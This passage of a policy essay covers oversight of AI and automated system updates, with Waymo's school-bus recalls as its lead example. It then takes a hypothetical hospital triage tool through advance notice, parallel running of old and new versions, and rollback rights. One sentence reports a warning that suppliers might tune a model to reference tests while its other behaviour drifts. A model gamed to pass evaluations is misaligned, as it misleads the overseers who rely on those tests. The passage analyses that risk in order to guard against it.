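Some Waymo cars stopped for school buses, then drove on while the buses' red lights were still flashing. Waymo stated in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that all the affected vehicles had received corrected software. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA was reviewing happened after that update, and that the regulator had begun to examine whether the repair was adequate. Some of the later reports could be due to Waymo cars driving more or schools watching more closely, so the count alone doesn't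 prove that the update had no effect.

Because Waymo owned every car, it could change its whole fleet quickly. In June it could update thousands of cars within two weeks, and it could switch off freeway driving while leaving the cars on city streets. In another recall in the spring, it similarly tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim measure, according to an NHTSA notice. But owning every car did not enable Waymo to know whether a repair would work, or ensure that it would restrict itself in time. The nationwide halt in November came only after California had acted.

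This is a good reason for C to keep a restriction in place after B installs a corrected tool. Nurses should keep reading the letters about patients over 80 until the new version has processed enough of them to show that mistakes are less common. A regulator could likewise treat a repair as complete only once there is evidence that it worked. Companies will tend to report installation instead, because it is much easier to prove.

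### Notice, parallel running and rollback

Three contract terms would help when separate companies share the work: notice of changes, a period when the old and new versions both run, and a right to return to the old version.

Abraham and Bucknall propose rules on which changes a supplier should disclose. A large shift in a model's capabilities or refusals would require a full new evaluation. A measurable drift in its answers to a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation. A change to a component such as the system prompt, a filter or the routing rules would require a logged disclosure within a fixed period, even if no one had measured an effect.

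The component rule would probably help C most, because D would know without running any tests that it had changed a filter. The proposed examples of components do not include numerical precision, which would be worth adding. Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations and warn that suppliers might tune a model to the reference tests while its other behaviour drifted.

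Disclosing a change afterward helps C investigate a fault but gives it no time to prevent one. Routine updates should therefore come with advance notice, perhaps 90 days for a tool like B's. Urgent corrections need an exception, because if A described a security weakness three months before repairing it, attackers would have that long to exploit it.

Notice does little for a hospital that can't test the new version, and running both versions in parallel makes testing much less work. For three months, B could send each of C's letters to both versions, while C acted only on the old version's grades. That would cover 600 letters. If the versions disagreed on 8% of them, specialists would need to read only 48 letters to learn which version did better. At ten minutes a letter, this would take eight hours, compared with 100 hours for the full set. C would still need to check a sample of the letters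 on which the versions agreed, because both could make the same mistake. D would have to run two models at once, and B should expect to pay for that.

A right to return to the previous version is most valuable in the first weeks after an update, when new faults are likely to appear and the old version still suits the patients. It doesn't help with drift, because if the tool fails because the district's population has aged, last year's version will fail too. Going back can also reopen a security hole or disrupt another system that the hospital has since adjusted to the new grades. The right should therefore cover the old instructions and filters as well as the old parameters, and the supplier should be able to refuse if the old version has a more dangerous flaw.

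A small clinic may be unable to use any of these rights, because it has neither the specialists nor enough letters. B could protect the clinic by introducing each update at ten larger hospitals first and waiting a month before updating the other 290. But patients at the ten hospitals would bear the risk for everyone else. If those hospitals ran both versions in parallel for that month, B could check about 2,000 letters for new mistakes before the new version determined anyone's waiting time.
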